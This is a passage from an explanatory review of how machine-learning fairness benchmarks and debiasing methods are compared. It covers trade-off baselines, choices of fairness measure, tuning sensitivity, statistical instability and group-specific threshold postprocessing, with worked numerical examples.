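| Win-win | Higher | Smaller | 86%, 12 points |
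| Good | Lower, but above the baseline | Smaller | 83%, 8 points |
| Poor | Lower, and below the baseline | Smaller | 77%, 8 points |
| Inverted | Higher | Larger | 86%, 24 points |
| Lose-lose | Lower | Larger | 83%, 24 points |

Outcomes in the good category also get a score, which is the area enclosed by the baseline and two lines drawn to it from the method's point, one horizontal and one vertical. In the example, the method is 4 points more accurate than the baseline at the same gap, and its gap is 8 points smaller at the same accuracy. The triangle has an area of ½ × 4 × 8 = 16.

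Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods and found that 49% of the outcomes were bad (15% poor and 34% lose-lose). In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended the test to 17 methods, counting variants, on eight tasks with seven kinds of classifier. They ran each combination 50 times and found that 25% of the outcomes were lose-lose.

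Part of that 25% is probably chance. Chen and colleagues compared each individual run with a baseline averaged over many runs. If accuracy and fairness scores varied independently, a method that did nothing would come out slightly worse on both in about a quarter of runs, and would look like a win-win in about another quarter.

Even with a shared baseline, the winner depends on how one counts the results. Reweighting had the largest share of win-win and good outcomes, at 77%, but the best result in only 13% of comparisons. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training examples and tunes the model for accuracy and fairness together, had the best result most often, in 30%. Counting best results also means ranking every win-win above every good outcome, so a gain of a hundredth of a point on both measures would rank above a large gain in fairness that lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point.

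The baseline is harder to beat when one class is very common. In one dataset, 87.3% of a Portuguese bank's customers did not take up a deposit account, so always predicting "no" is 87.3% accurate. A classifier with 90% accuracy could therefore eliminate its gap in approval rates by overwriting every prediction with "no", and lose less than three points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues found the worst trade-offs on this dataset and attributed them to the difficulty of imbalanced data, but the strong baseline may be part of the reason.

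Fairea also fails for some fairness measures, such as the difference in error rates between groups. In the US census data that Chen and colleagues used, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone gives a 20-point gap in error rates. Overwriting can therefore widen the gap instead of closing it, which leaves no trade-off to serve as a baseline. Chen and colleagues had to drop the measure from this part of their study.

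Researchers still use the benchmark to support claims about new methods. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested Correlation Tuning, which changes the recorded group of some people in the training data. For example, it relabels some men with high incomes as women until sex and income are no longer correlated. One version calculates how many people to relabel, and another searches for the number that gives the best combined accuracy and fairness. Across ten tasks and six kinds of classifier, the share of win-win and good outcomes was 79.9% with the search and 79.2% without it. MirrorFair, the best of the five earlier methods they tested, reached 76.7%, and LTDD, which repairs biased features in the training data, reached 61.9%.

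The search optimizes accuracy and the same three gaps that the benchmark measures, but any advantage this gives it can't explain much of the result, because the version without a search did almost as well. The lead over LTDD is large. The lead over MirrorFair is about three points in how often each method beats random overwriting, and it doesn't show which offers more fairness at the accuracy a particular user needs.

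## How much of a ranking comes from the fairness measure, the tuning and chance?

Someone who has settled on a selection rule, or on comparing whole curves, still has to turn each model's many rates into a fairness score. For BIOS, researchers usually add up the gaps over the groups in each profession, then take a root mean square over the professions. Other papers combine the same rates differently. Han and colleagues describe most of the alternatives with one formula, the generalized mean of n positive numbers:

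M(p) = ((v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

This is the ordinary average when p = 1 and the root mean square when p = 2. As p rises, larger numbers count for more, until only the largest counts at p = ∞. As p falls, smaller numbers count for more, until only the smallest counts at p = −∞. The numbers can be gaps, the groups' own scores, or the ratio of each group's score to the average. A high p gives extra weight to the worst-treated groups if the numbers are gaps, and a low p does so if they are scores.

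### Two models, seven measures

Suppose a class has four equally large groups. Model 1 has true positive rates of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.66, and Model 2 has 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.70. The overall rates are 0.84 and 0.80, respectively. The gap from the overall rate is 0.06 for three of Model 1's groups and 0.18 for the fourth, and it is 0.10 for every group in Model 2.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Fairer model |
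|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap (p = 1) | 0.090 | 0.100 | 1 |
| Root mean square gap (p = 2) | 0.104 | 0.100 | 2 |
| Largest gap (p = ∞) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Lowest score (p = −∞) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Generalized mean of scores, p = −5 | 0.789 | 0.765 | 1 |
| Lowest ratio to the overall rate | 0.79 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Groups within 0.08 of the overall rate | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 |

Model 1 leaves one group far behind, and Model 2 leaves two groups behind by less. For gaps, the order changes at a p of about 1.7, so the common choices of 1 and 2 rank the models in opposite orders. The fifth row uses the exponent from a public competition on detecting toxic comments, whose organizers wanted low-scoring groups to count for more. Model 1 still ranks first in that row because its average is higher. Model 2 overtakes it only when p falls below about −11.

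Group sizes also affect the mean gap, because each gap is the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. If the fourth group made up 1% of the class and the other three were equally large, Model 1's overall rate would be almost 0.90 and its mean gap would fall from 0.090 to 0.061, while Model 2's mean gap would stay at 0.100. Model 1's lead would grow from 0.010 to 0.039 even though no group's rate had changed.

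Han and colleagues recommend choosing the unit first: scores for someone who cares how well the model serves the worst-off group, gaps for differences between groups, and ratios for those differences in relative terms. The exponent then depends on whether the extremes or the general spread matters more. They also ask researchers to report how they combined the groups, how they combined the classes, and why. This is good advice, but a reason written after seeing the results proves little, since the table can be used to justify either model.

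Measures can disagree more sharply when they compare different rates. NH-Fair, the image benchmark by Tan and colleagues, includes MCDP, a method that adds a penalty for unfairness to the training objective. On HAM10000, the skin images grouped by age, MCDP had the highest scores of any method on demographic parity (99.6 out of 100) and equalized odds (99.5), compared with about 81 and 87 for the standard model. But it also had the lowest AUC, both overall (83.0) and for the worst-off age group (80.3). About 86% of the images show benign lesions, so a classifier that called nearly everything benign would also score close to 100 on both fairness measures.

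### One setting for every method

Researchers often compare debiasing methods by training them all with the same settings. FFB, an earlier benchmark, did this for methods that work during training and found that HSIC offered the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. HSIC penalizes statistical dependence on the protected attribute, and estimates that dependence by comparing pairs of examples within each training batch.

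*Different Horses for Different Courses* reruns FFB's code on its seven tabular datasets and seven methods, but also varies the batch size, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) and the network's architecture. On Adult, a US census dataset about income, HSIC did best under FFB's settings, but PRemover and DiffDP matched or beat it under others. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train, while two adversarial methods that had not stood out before, AdvDebias and LAFTR, had good fairness scores. Few developers would choose those settings for accuracy, but someone with little computing time might use them.

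FFB also combined its results across datasets, most of them large. HSIC did not clearly win on the two small ones, COMPAS (reoffending) and German credit, probably because training on these used small batches, which give HSIC fewer pairs to compare. LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but was competitive on COMPAS, which had the fewest input columns after conversion to numbers. FFB suggests that the extra columns in the other datasets make LAFTR's task harder, but does not test this.

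In the experiment described earlier, most methods became competitive when each could use its best settings. That conclusion comes from comparing plotted frontiers by eye. A frontier drawn from many seeds and settings also keeps the luckiest runs, which favors methods whose results vary most. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against FFB's ranking than for the methods being equally good.

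If several methods do offer similar trade-offs, users can choose between them by running time. On the largest census-income dataset, DiffDP took 6 minutes 50 seconds per run, about the same as the standard model, and HSIC took just over 10 minutes.

### A rule against harming either group

NH-Fair tunes each method separately. Tan and colleagues tried 100 to 200 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and used more than 10,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. They compared the standard model with 13 other methods, including general-purpose ones such as data augmentation.

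They picked the other methods' models with the no-harm rule outlined earlier, which starts from a standard model chosen by DTO. The DTO had one axis per group, and its ideal point combined the best score any candidate reached for each group. The rule sorts the other methods' models into four zones by how each group fares compared with the standard model. Suppose the standard model is 90% accurate for the advantaged group and 80% for the disadvantaged one.

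| Zone | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Example (%) | Which model the rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Better | Better | 93 and 81 | Smallest gap |
| Sub-optimal | Worse | Better | 88 and 82 | Smallest gap |
| Degradation | Worse | Worse | 85 and 79 | Closest to the standard model |
| Unwanted | Better | Worse | 92 and 78 | None |

The rule picks from the first of these zones that contains any models. In the degradation zone it ignores the gap, because the smallest gap there could belong to a model that guesses at random. This guards against the worst cases of levelling down.

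Tan and colleagues call the optimal zone "fairness without harm", but a model can fall in that zone even if it widens the gap, as in the example, where the gap grows from 10 points to 12. The rule would also rank that model above one with accuracies of 89.9% and 86%, which raises the disadvantaged group's accuracy by six points and lowers the other group's by a tenth of a point. A hospital that refuses to make care worse for any patient might want such a strict rule, but someone whose main aim is to help the disadvantaged group would not.

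No method led on every dataset. Excluding RandAugment, the data augmentation method, there were 83 combinations of method and dataset. On the test data, both groups did better than under the standard model in 22 of these, and both did worse in 39. Only the disadvantaged group did better in 9, and only the advantaged group did better in 13. Many of these differences are small, but the debiasing methods made results worse for both groups more often than they improved them for both. Zong and colleagues had also found no method that significantly beat the standard model on medical images.

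The results also depend on whether a dataset is about people. Waterbirds, one of the seven datasets, contains pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the backgrounds are the groups. Several methods improved accuracy, equalized odds and demographic parity together on Waterbirds, which happened much less often on the datasets about people. Tan and colleagues therefore warn that datasets that aren't about people can make debiasing look easier than it is.

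### Does augmentation make a model fairer?

The abstract of the NH-Fair paper reports consistent "parity gains without sacrificing utility" from data augmentation. RandAugment's random distortions included rotations and shifts but not color changes, which could have altered skin tone. The table gives the change from the standard model in points, calculated from averages over five runs. Scores are AUC for HAM10000 and Fitz17k and accuracy for the other datasets.

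| Dataset | Overall score | Worst-off group's score | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | +0.15 | +0.13 | +0.04 |
| UTKFace | +0.44 | +0.41 | +0.08 |
| FairFace | +1.61 | +1.35 | +0.57 |
| Facet | +0.28 | +0.69 | −0.53 |
| HAM10000 | +0.74 | 0.00 | +0.88 |
| Fitz17k | +1.55 | +1.76 | −0.41 |
| Waterbirds | +0.46 | +0.32 | +0.27 |

RandAugment widened the gap on five of the seven datasets, but it raised the worst-off group's score on six and left it unchanged on the other. So the claim holds if fairness means the score of the worst-off group, but not if it means a smaller gap. On the other two measures, RandAugment improved demographic parity on five datasets and equalized odds on four.

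The wider gaps are weak evidence that augmentation makes models less equal. On FairFace, where the task is to classify faces by ethnicity, the gap grew by 0.57 points, or about 1.6 standard errors. None of the other six changes in the gap, in either direction, is much more than one standard error. But the gain for the worst-off group on FairFace is about six standard errors. Augmentation seems to make models more accurate for everyone and to have no detectable effect on the difference between groups.

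The selection rule may also have hidden some of RandAugment's benefit. On HAM10000, the RandAugment model with the best overall score on the development data had a worst-group AUC of 85.3 and a gap of 4.6 points on the test data. The model that the no-harm rule picked for its small gap had a lower worst-group AUC, 84.7, and a larger gap, 5.0 points.

### How well tuned was the standard model?

A debiasing method can look good because the standard model it is compared with is weak. In the main comparison, Tan and colleagues chose for each method between two optimizers, SGD and Adam, which are procedures for adjusting a network's weights during training. In a separate test on the standard model alone, they also tried AdamW and Adagrad.

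On Fitz17k, changing the optimizer did as much for the standard model as augmentation had done.

| Model on Fitz17k | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model in the main comparison (SGD) | 89.7 | 88.4 | 2.9 |
| RandAugment | 91.3 | 90.2 | 2.5 |
| Standard model with AdamW | 91.4 | 90.5 | 2.1 |

On Waterbirds, Adagrad raised the standard model's worst-group accuracy from 84.2% to 87.1%, while RandAugment reached 84.5%. RandAugment might improve with these optimizers too, but nobody has run that comparison. On FairFace, RandAugment still beat the standard model with all four optimizers on overall and worst-group accuracy.

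Tan and colleagues compared how much the standard model's results varied with the optimizer, the batch size and the depth of the network. Across seven datasets and five measures, the optimizer caused the most variation in 23 of the 35 cases. They recommend tuning the optimizer first when tuning resources are limited. The main comparison used one batch size and one network depth for every method, although both had large effects on the Waterbirds results.

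Models that need no training for the task are also sensitive to such choices. NH-Fair includes large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. One of them, Google's Gemma 3 12B, judged whether people in the CelebA photographs had wavy hair. The gap between its accuracy for men and for women was 1.8 percentage points with one wording of the question and 23.6 with another. Accuracy for the worse-off group was about 65% with both wordings, so the larger gap came almost entirely from higher accuracy for the other group. Most rewordings had a much smaller effect.

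### When debiasing disappears on new data

RandAugment was the only method whose picks all stayed in the same zone on the test data. GapReg and DFR did worst, since only two of their seven picks did. Even so, RandAugment's worst-group score on HAM10000 was within about a hundredth of a point of the standard model's.

The clearest case is DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a finished standard model, using data with balanced groups. All seven of its picks were better for both groups on the development data, but on the test data only two were, and three were worse for both. On CelebA, DFR's accuracy was within 0.01 points of the standard model's, so its zone there was close to random. On FairFace, its accuracy was 3.6 points lower, which is a real failure. Searching through so many settings makes such failures more likely.

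In *Debiasing classifiers* (2020), Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues looked for this problem with many more repetitions. They applied three debiasing methods to nine tabular datasets, using a new random split into training and test data for each of 100 runs. The first method, reweighing, gives some training examples more weight. The second randomly flips some of the finished classifier's predictions to equalize true and false positive rates across groups. The third, which they designed for the study, also flips predictions but can target any measure built from the counts of right and wrong answers.

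On nearly every dataset, fairness on the test data varied widely between runs, and in many runs the debiased classifier was less fair than the original. On four datasets, no method reached full fairness. A method that worked on one split of the data could have no effect on another. The uncertainty in fairness was usually about ten times the uncertainty in accuracy, so the number of runs needed to determine which model is more accurate may be far too small to determine which is fairer.

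Part of this failure comes from the choice of measure. Reweighing, as the study used it, aims at demographic parity, which none of the nine experiments measured. Five measured whether the people the classifier rejects are equally likely, in each group, to belong to the positive class. A method can succeed at its own goal and still make that measure worse. All the classifiers used default settings, so the study can't show how much tuning would have improved the methods.

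### Why fairness is harder to measure than accuracy

Agrawal and colleagues explain the variation with a theorem about a combined score that gives weight w to unfairness and the remaining weight to classification error. As the number of people m grows, the variance of the measured score approaches a limit divided by m. The part of that limit due to the fairness term alone is

w² × Σ over groups of k² × σ² / π

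Here π is a group's share of the data, σ² is the variance of the outcome within the group, and k is how strongly the fairness term responds to that group's rate. Because π is in the denominator, a small group can account for most of the total.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 qualified applicants and the true positive rate is 80% in both of two groups. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the measured gap between the two rates is 2.5 points. With 20 people in one group and 980 in the other, it is 9.0 points. The standard error of the overall true positive rate is 1.3 points in both cases.

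In tests with 20,000 artificial examples, Agrawal and colleagues found that fairness varied more as one group became rarer. Their formula makes the variance of fairness inversely proportional to the group's share, so cutting the share to a quarter should about double the standard deviation. But they describe the standard deviation itself as inversely proportional to the share, which would quadruple it.

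The theorem covers a classifier that is already fixed and measured on a random sample. It explains why the measured fairness of any classifier is unreliable when a group is small. Agrawal and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that debiasing makes a classifier less stable, which the theorem doesn't prove. This is plausible, since a method that adjusts a classifier to close a measured gap will also respond to the noise in that gap.

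If so, debiasing at less than full strength could work better on new data. Partial reweighing, for instance, gives each training example a weight somewhere between 1 and the full debiasing weight. In 12 of the 27 combinations of method and dataset, partial debiasing gave a fairer classifier on the test data than full debiasing did. Some of these 12 results may be due to luck, because there are many partial strengths to try and only one full strength.

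### Different datasets, different winners

Most fairness papers use a few familiar datasets. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets ranging from 118 records to more than 3.2 million. Many contain several protected attributes, which gave 136 combinations of dataset and attribute. They trained a logistic regression and seven debiasing methods five times on each combination, for a total of 5,440 models.

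Many of the changes in accuracy or fairness were no larger than 0.01, so the methods often had almost no effect. Three methods tended to rank well, but their positions varied between combinations and none consistently ranked first. The best known of the three, adversarial debiasing, often improved fairness at a large loss of accuracy. Another, LFR, sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

Simson and colleagues then tried to predict each method's effect on equalized odds from the properties of the data. How well the other columns predict the protected attribute mattered for every method. The difference in base rates between groups was important for some methods and almost irrelevant for others. The effect of adversarial debiasing depended more on the mix of column types, such as the share of columns with only two values. These are correlations, so they suggest where a method might fail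 but don't explain why.

On the three most widely used datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German credit), only four of the seven methods came first on equalized odds or demographic parity. In the full collection, all seven came first on equalized odds at least once. Simson and colleagues take this as a reason to test on more varied data. It is weak evidence that each method suits particular data, because all seven would almost certainly win at least once in 136 comparisons even if they were equally good and chance decided each winner.

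The 44 datasets are also less varied than their number suggests. Four are versions of the German credit data, four come from the same Portuguese bank, and ten come from one US census survey. Nearly 60% of the 44 come from the United States.

### What repeated runs and rank tests can establish

Training a model five times with different random seeds shows how much its scores depend on the seed. If all five runs use the same test set, they can't show how much the scores depend on who is in it. A group with 20 people in the test set has the same 20 people every time. Repeated divisions of the data, like those of Agrawal and colleagues, capture both sources of variation. But their 100 results are not independent. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, so any two training sets from the same division shared eight ninths of their examples. Dividing the standard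 deviation by √100 would therefore make the average look more certain than it is.

Neither kind of repetition shows whether a method would do well on a different dataset. To test this, Tan and colleagues compared 13 methods on seven datasets, using the same rank tests as Zong and colleagues. They left out one method that can't handle more than two classes. By the formula given earlier, two methods differ significantly only if their average ranks are at least 6.9 places apart.

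These are the average ranks of three competitors, calculated from the published scores, where 1 is best and 13 is worst:

| Method | Overall score | Worst-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Standard model | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GroupDRO | 8.4 | – | 4.1 |

The best and worst of the 13 competitors are only 5.7 places apart on the gap, so the test finds no significant difference between any two of them. On the overall score, RandAugment is significantly better than two methods, but not significantly better than the standard model. No method could have been, because even one that came first on every dataset would have been less than seven places ahead of the standard model. The test therefore can't distinguish a set of useless methods from one that contains a good method. RandAugment's lead of 3.1 places on the overall score would need about 34 datasets to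 be significant.

A test with a single question needs far less data. RandAugment had a higher overall score than the standard model on all seven datasets. If the two were equally good, this would happen by luck once in 128 tries. But Tan and colleagues picked out RandAugment after seeing the results of 13 methods, and the chance that at least one of them would do this by luck could be as high as 10%. A new study that set out to compare only these two would avoid that problem. The same calculation gives no reason to think that augmentation widens the gap, because a split at least as uneven as five to two happens by luck 45% of the time.

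The choice between two models with nearly the same scores still matters to the people they classify, because the models can give the same person different predictions. *Different Horses for Different Courses* measures the share of people who get conflicting predictions from a set of similarly accurate models. On the Adult dataset, this share was 17% for the standard model, 30% for DiffDP and 47% for AdvDebias.

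## Do group-specific thresholds beat every other method?

One of the oldest and simplest debiasing methods is to train a model for accuracy alone, then give each group its own cut-off for a positive decision. Researchers often treat this as a baseline that newer methods improve on. Cruz and Hardt tested that assumption on 11,000 models in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023, published in 2024). On every dataset, they adjusted the cut-offs of one accurate model and matched or beat the accuracy of all the other models at every level of fairness. If this holds generally, one method's trade-off curve does lie above all the others.

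### One score and several cut-offs

When a bank approves everyone who scores above a cut-off, raising the cut-off turns away more people who would default, but also more who would repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed choosing a separate cut-off for each group after training so that the groups' error rates match. This is a form of postprocessing, which means adjusting a finished model's outputs.

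Cruz and Hardt use a looser version that lets the rates differ by up to a chosen amount r:

|P(approved | group a, outcome y) − P(approved | group b, outcome y)| ≤ r

The limit applies to every pair of groups, for people who would repay and for people who would default. At r = 0, it requires equalized odds. The method picks the most accurate set of cut-offs within the limit.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants in each of two groups, and 600 in group A and 400 in group B would repay.

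| Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | Repayers approved (A, B) | Defaulters approved (A, B) | Largest gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 90%, 70% | 40%, 15% | 25 | 78.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 80%, 70% | 27.5%, 15% | 12.5 | 78.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 80%, 80% | 27.5%, 23.3% | 4.2 | 77.5% |

Of these three options, a bank that allows a gap of up to 15 points would use the second, and one that allows up to 5 points would use the third. Narrowing the gap from 25 points to about 4 lowers accuracy by one point.

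Closing the gap completely is harder. With cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4, the bank approves 80% of repayers in both groups but a larger share of defaulters in group A, because the score separates good and bad borrowers less well there. To equalize the rate for defaulters too, the bank could ignore the score for about 7% of group B and approve 80% of those people at random. This would add 25 bad loans in group B without approving any more repayers, and lower the bank's accuracy to about 76%.

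Equal opportunity applies only to the repayers, so with a fine-grained score it never requires random decisions. Allowing a small gap between groups can also make random decisions unnecessary, as a gap of 5 points did in one of Cruz and Hardt's examples.

Postprocessing takes little compute, because one trained model can supply every point on the fairness-accuracy curve. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) applies this approach to demographic parity. After training, the user sets the largest acceptable difference in approval rates between groups, and the method changes the cut-offs only if the original ones produce a larger difference.

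### How unprocessing makes two models comparable

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons put postprocessing at a disadvantage in two ways. First, researchers usually required it to equalize error rates exactly, the only option in popular software packages, while its rivals left some gap and kept more accuracy. Second, the methods started from different underlying models, so a rival could look better just because its model was better.

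Their example compares two models that predict income, one picked for its accuracy and the other for its average of accuracy and fairness. Neither is better on both measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first model has 81% accuracy and a fairness gap of 38 points, while the second has 78% accuracy and a gap of 10 points. The second model might be less accurate because its scores predict income less well, or only because some accuracy was traded for fairness.

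Unprocessing can distinguish between these explanations. It keeps the fairer model's scores but gives each group the cut-off that maximizes accuracy, with no limit on the gap. If accuracy then rises to 80%, still below the accurate model's 81%, the accurate model seems to have the better scores. Postprocessing it down to a gap of 10 points should then give more than 78% accuracy. In the real income data, Cruz and Hardt found that the accurate model stayed ahead after unprocessing, and that its curve stayed ahead once they postprocessed both models.

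Unprocessing barely changes a standard model. Such models tend to be calibrated within each group, meaning that about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 really do have the positive outcome, whichever group they belong to. With calibrated scores, the cut-off that minimizes the cost of mistakes is the same for every group:

cut-off = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

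If both mistakes cost the same, the cut-off is 0.5.

### Testing 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from a US census survey: income, employment, public health insurance, commuting time and changes of address. Each dataset has between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows. They ran every task with four racial groups and again with only the two largest. They also used a medical-expenditure survey of about 49,000 people to predict who would use medical services at least ten times a year. This made 11 tests, each with 1,000 models.

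Cruz and Hardt used four types of learner: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They ran each learner alone and with each fairness method that was compatible with it. Of the five fairness methods, two change the data before training and three constrain the training itself. For each of the 20 resulting combinations, they trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings.

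In each test, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and chose the one that was most accurate on the development set. They then postprocessed that model at values of r in steps of 0.01 and compared its results on the test set with those of the 1,000 original models. In all 11 tests, the postprocessed model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals.

This was a demanding test, because Cruz and Hardt had chosen their model beforehand, while any of the 1,000 rivals could have won by luck on the test set. Postprocessing was also fast, usually taking a few seconds to find the cut-offs once the scores were available, while one training-time method took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

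Some of the 11 tests are weaker evidence than others. The confidence intervals on the medical data were wide, so a rival could be somewhat better without the test detecting it. In the two-group versions of the employment and address tasks, the most accurate model already had a gap below one point, so no method could reduce it much. Hardt also co-invented the method, although the code and the results for each model are public.

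The most accurate scores did not always come from a standard model. With four groups, the model chosen on three of the five census tasks had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to the fairness method finding more accurate scores, perhaps partly because some of these methods use far more computing time. Their results therefore support taking the most accurate scores available, whatever method produced them, and then setting cut-offs by group, but they don't show that fairness methods are useless during training.

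### Why a good score is enough

Hardt and colleagues had already proved that postprocessing is optimal if the score is ideal, meaning that it gives the true probability of the positive outcome based on everything known about the person, including their group. If any rival classifier approves, for example, 30% of the people in group A who have a 70% chance of repaying, the bank could approve a random 30% of them instead. They all have the same chance of repaying, so the expected numbers of good and bad loans would be the same.

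If the bank does this at every score and in every group, it matches the rival's accuracy and error rates using only the score and the group. So no other way of using the data can do better than the best rule based on score and group. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, that rule is a cut-off for each group, with some random decisions where exact equality requires them.

Real scores aren't ideal, so Hardt and colleagues also limit how much accuracy an imperfect score can lose:

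extra error ≤ 2√2 × d

Here d measures how far the score is from ideal. It is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the share of people above that cut-off under the real score and under the ideal one, among people with the same group and true outcome. If d is one percentage point, postprocessing could have an error rate up to 2.8 points higher than the best possible classifier that satisfies equalized odds. Debiasing methods often differ by less than that, so the theorem alone can't show that postprocessing will beat a particular alternative.

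### Cases where postprocessing fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case where postprocessing does no better than chance. In one version, half the people have the positive outcome, group membership matches the outcome for 90% of people, and one other feature matches it for 80%. Among people with the same outcome, that feature is unrelated to group.

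The most accurate classifier ignores the feature and uses only the person's group, approving everyone in one group and nobody in the other. It is right 90% of the time. Its answers contain no information beyond the person's group, so postprocessing can equalize the error rates only by treating everyone alike, which lowers accuracy to 50%. A classifier that used the feature instead would satisfy equalized odds and be right 80% of the time.

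The failure happens because the classifier gives only yes-or-no answers. The true probabilities are more informative:

| | With the feature | Without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Group with more positive outcomes | 97% | 69% |
| Other group | 31% | 3% |

Cut-offs of 0.8 for the top row and 0.2 for the bottom row approve exactly the people with the feature and give 80% accuracy. Developers should therefore postprocess scores rather than finished decisions.

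Even with access to scores, group-specific thresholds can fail if the model is too simple. If the model can use only one input, training will select group membership, and the scores will contain no information about the other feature for any threshold to recover. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers generally need to account for fairness during training. They propose training with a fairness constraint and then postprocessing to reduce the gap further.

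Their example also shows why unprocessing can't prove that one model is better at every level of fairness. The classifier based on group is more accurate when the gap has no limit, but the one based on the feature is far better at r = 0. Cruz and Hardt found no such reversal in their experiments. They suggest that gradient boosting on large tables produces nearly ideal scores, but acknowledge that this may be less true on smaller datasets.

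### What every frontier model has in common

*Fairness vs Performance*, a June 2026 conference paper, has a theorem that covers the whole frontier, not just exact equality. The theorem applies to yes-or-no decisions about people with a yes-or-no outcome. It assumes that the true probability of the outcome is known, that the rule may treat groups differently, and that fairness is a single score calculated from each group's average benefit. Under these assumptions, every rule on the frontier uses one probability cut-off per group.

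For demographic parity, suppose a bank approves some people in group A who have a 40% chance of repaying and rejects an equal number from the same group who have an 80% chance. Swapping those decisions leaves the group's approval rate unchanged but raises the expected number of repaid loans, so the original rule was not on the frontier. The full proof uses similar swaps for other measures.

The theorem doesn't cover equalized odds, which compares two rates at once, so it doesn't explain Cruz and Hardt's results directly. It also doesn't cover tasks with many classes, such as the 28 professions in BIOS.

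Group-specific cut-offs can also favour the people least likely to benefit. One example in the paper works like a treatment that helps sick people and harms healthy ones by an equal amount. When the gap in average benefit between two invented groups had to be below 0.18, the frontier rule treated people in one group only if their chance of being sick was *below* a cut-off. Denying treatment to the people most likely to need it lowered that group's average benefit and so narrowed the gap. Few people would call this fair, so a rule can be on the frontier for a given fairness score and still be indefensible if making one group worse off improves the score.

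The theorem also implies that any method that reaches the frontier without setting cut-offs explicitly must make the same decisions as a rule with group-specific cut-offs. *Fairness vs Performance* looks for this pattern in PF-SMG, an algorithm that balances accuracy against the difference in approval rates during training. PF-SMG predicted incomes on the Adult dataset without access to the protected attribute. At a setting where approval rates differed by about 5 points, it still approved one group at lower estimated probabilities than the other, apparently because other features contained enough information about group membership.

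PF-SMG's cut-offs were blurred, and explicit cut-offs gave a clearly better curve. Only part of that advantage came from knowing each person's group, because at the most accurate setting both methods used about the same cut-off for everyone and PF-SMG was still less accurate. The paper acknowledges that this is a single example.

### Knowing a person's group, and using it

Group-specific cut-offs require the decision maker to know each person's group, and using that information may be illegal as disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race or sex. *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) points out that section 106 of the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment, and says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act puts similar restrictions on lenders. The method with the best trade-off curve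 may therefore be unavailable in hiring and lending, two of the most common examples in fairness research.

Singh and colleagues propose a single cut-off for everyone, chosen to minimize

α × false negative rate + β × false positive rate + γ × gap in true positive rates,

where the user sets the three weights. If this cut-off would select more people than an organization can serve, the method raises it until the number fits. In their experiments, capacity determined the cut-off in more than 80% of the configurations, so changing the weight on fairness often had no effect. A single cut-off can't adjust one group's error rates without also changing the other's, which leaves little room to improve fairness.

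It is less clear how the law should treat a model like PF-SMG, which never receives the protected attribute but still approves the groups at different probabilities. *Fairness vs Performance* raises but does not answer this question. If courts looked only at the inputs, they could allow PF-SMG and ban explicit cut-offs that lead to much the same decisions.

When a person's group is unknown, a model can estimate the probability that they belong to each group. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, derive the best rule for this case. For demographic parity with two classes, each person's cut-off is the average of the group cut-offs, weighted by these probabilities. With cut-offs of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, someone with a 75% chance of belonging to group A gets a cut-off of 0.55.

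Errors in these estimates can leave a gap between the groups and can reduce accuracy sharply when the allowed gap is small. Estimating group membership may not solve the legal problem either, since the cut-off still depends on a person's likely race or sex.

Small groups cause another problem, because a cut-off chosen from a few people's results may not work on new data. In Xian and Zhao's analysis, the possible error in the gap is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data and shrinks only with the square root of the number of people. This mattered little in Cruz and Hardt's census datasets because they were so large, but it could matter much more in a hospital with a few hundred scans, where fairness measurements are already unreliable.

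Group-specific thresholds can't improve measures that don't depend on a threshold, such as the worst-group AUC that Zong and colleagues used. Raising that AUC requires better scores from the classifier.

### Does the result extend to text and images?

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data and equalized odds. Scores from text or images may be much further from ideal, which would weaken the case for postprocessing. But constraints applied during training also work poorly on such data because, as Zietlow and colleagues found, large networks make almost no training errors for them to correct. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, avoids this problem by setting thresholds on held-out data.

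Xian and Zhao included BIOS in their experiments, with gender as the protected attribute and BERT as the base model. A single cut-off per group is not enough for 28 professions, so their method adjusts each profession's score up or down according to the person's likely gender, then picks the profession with the highest adjusted score. For example, if the classifier recognizes too few female surgeons, the method can raise women's scores for "surgeon".

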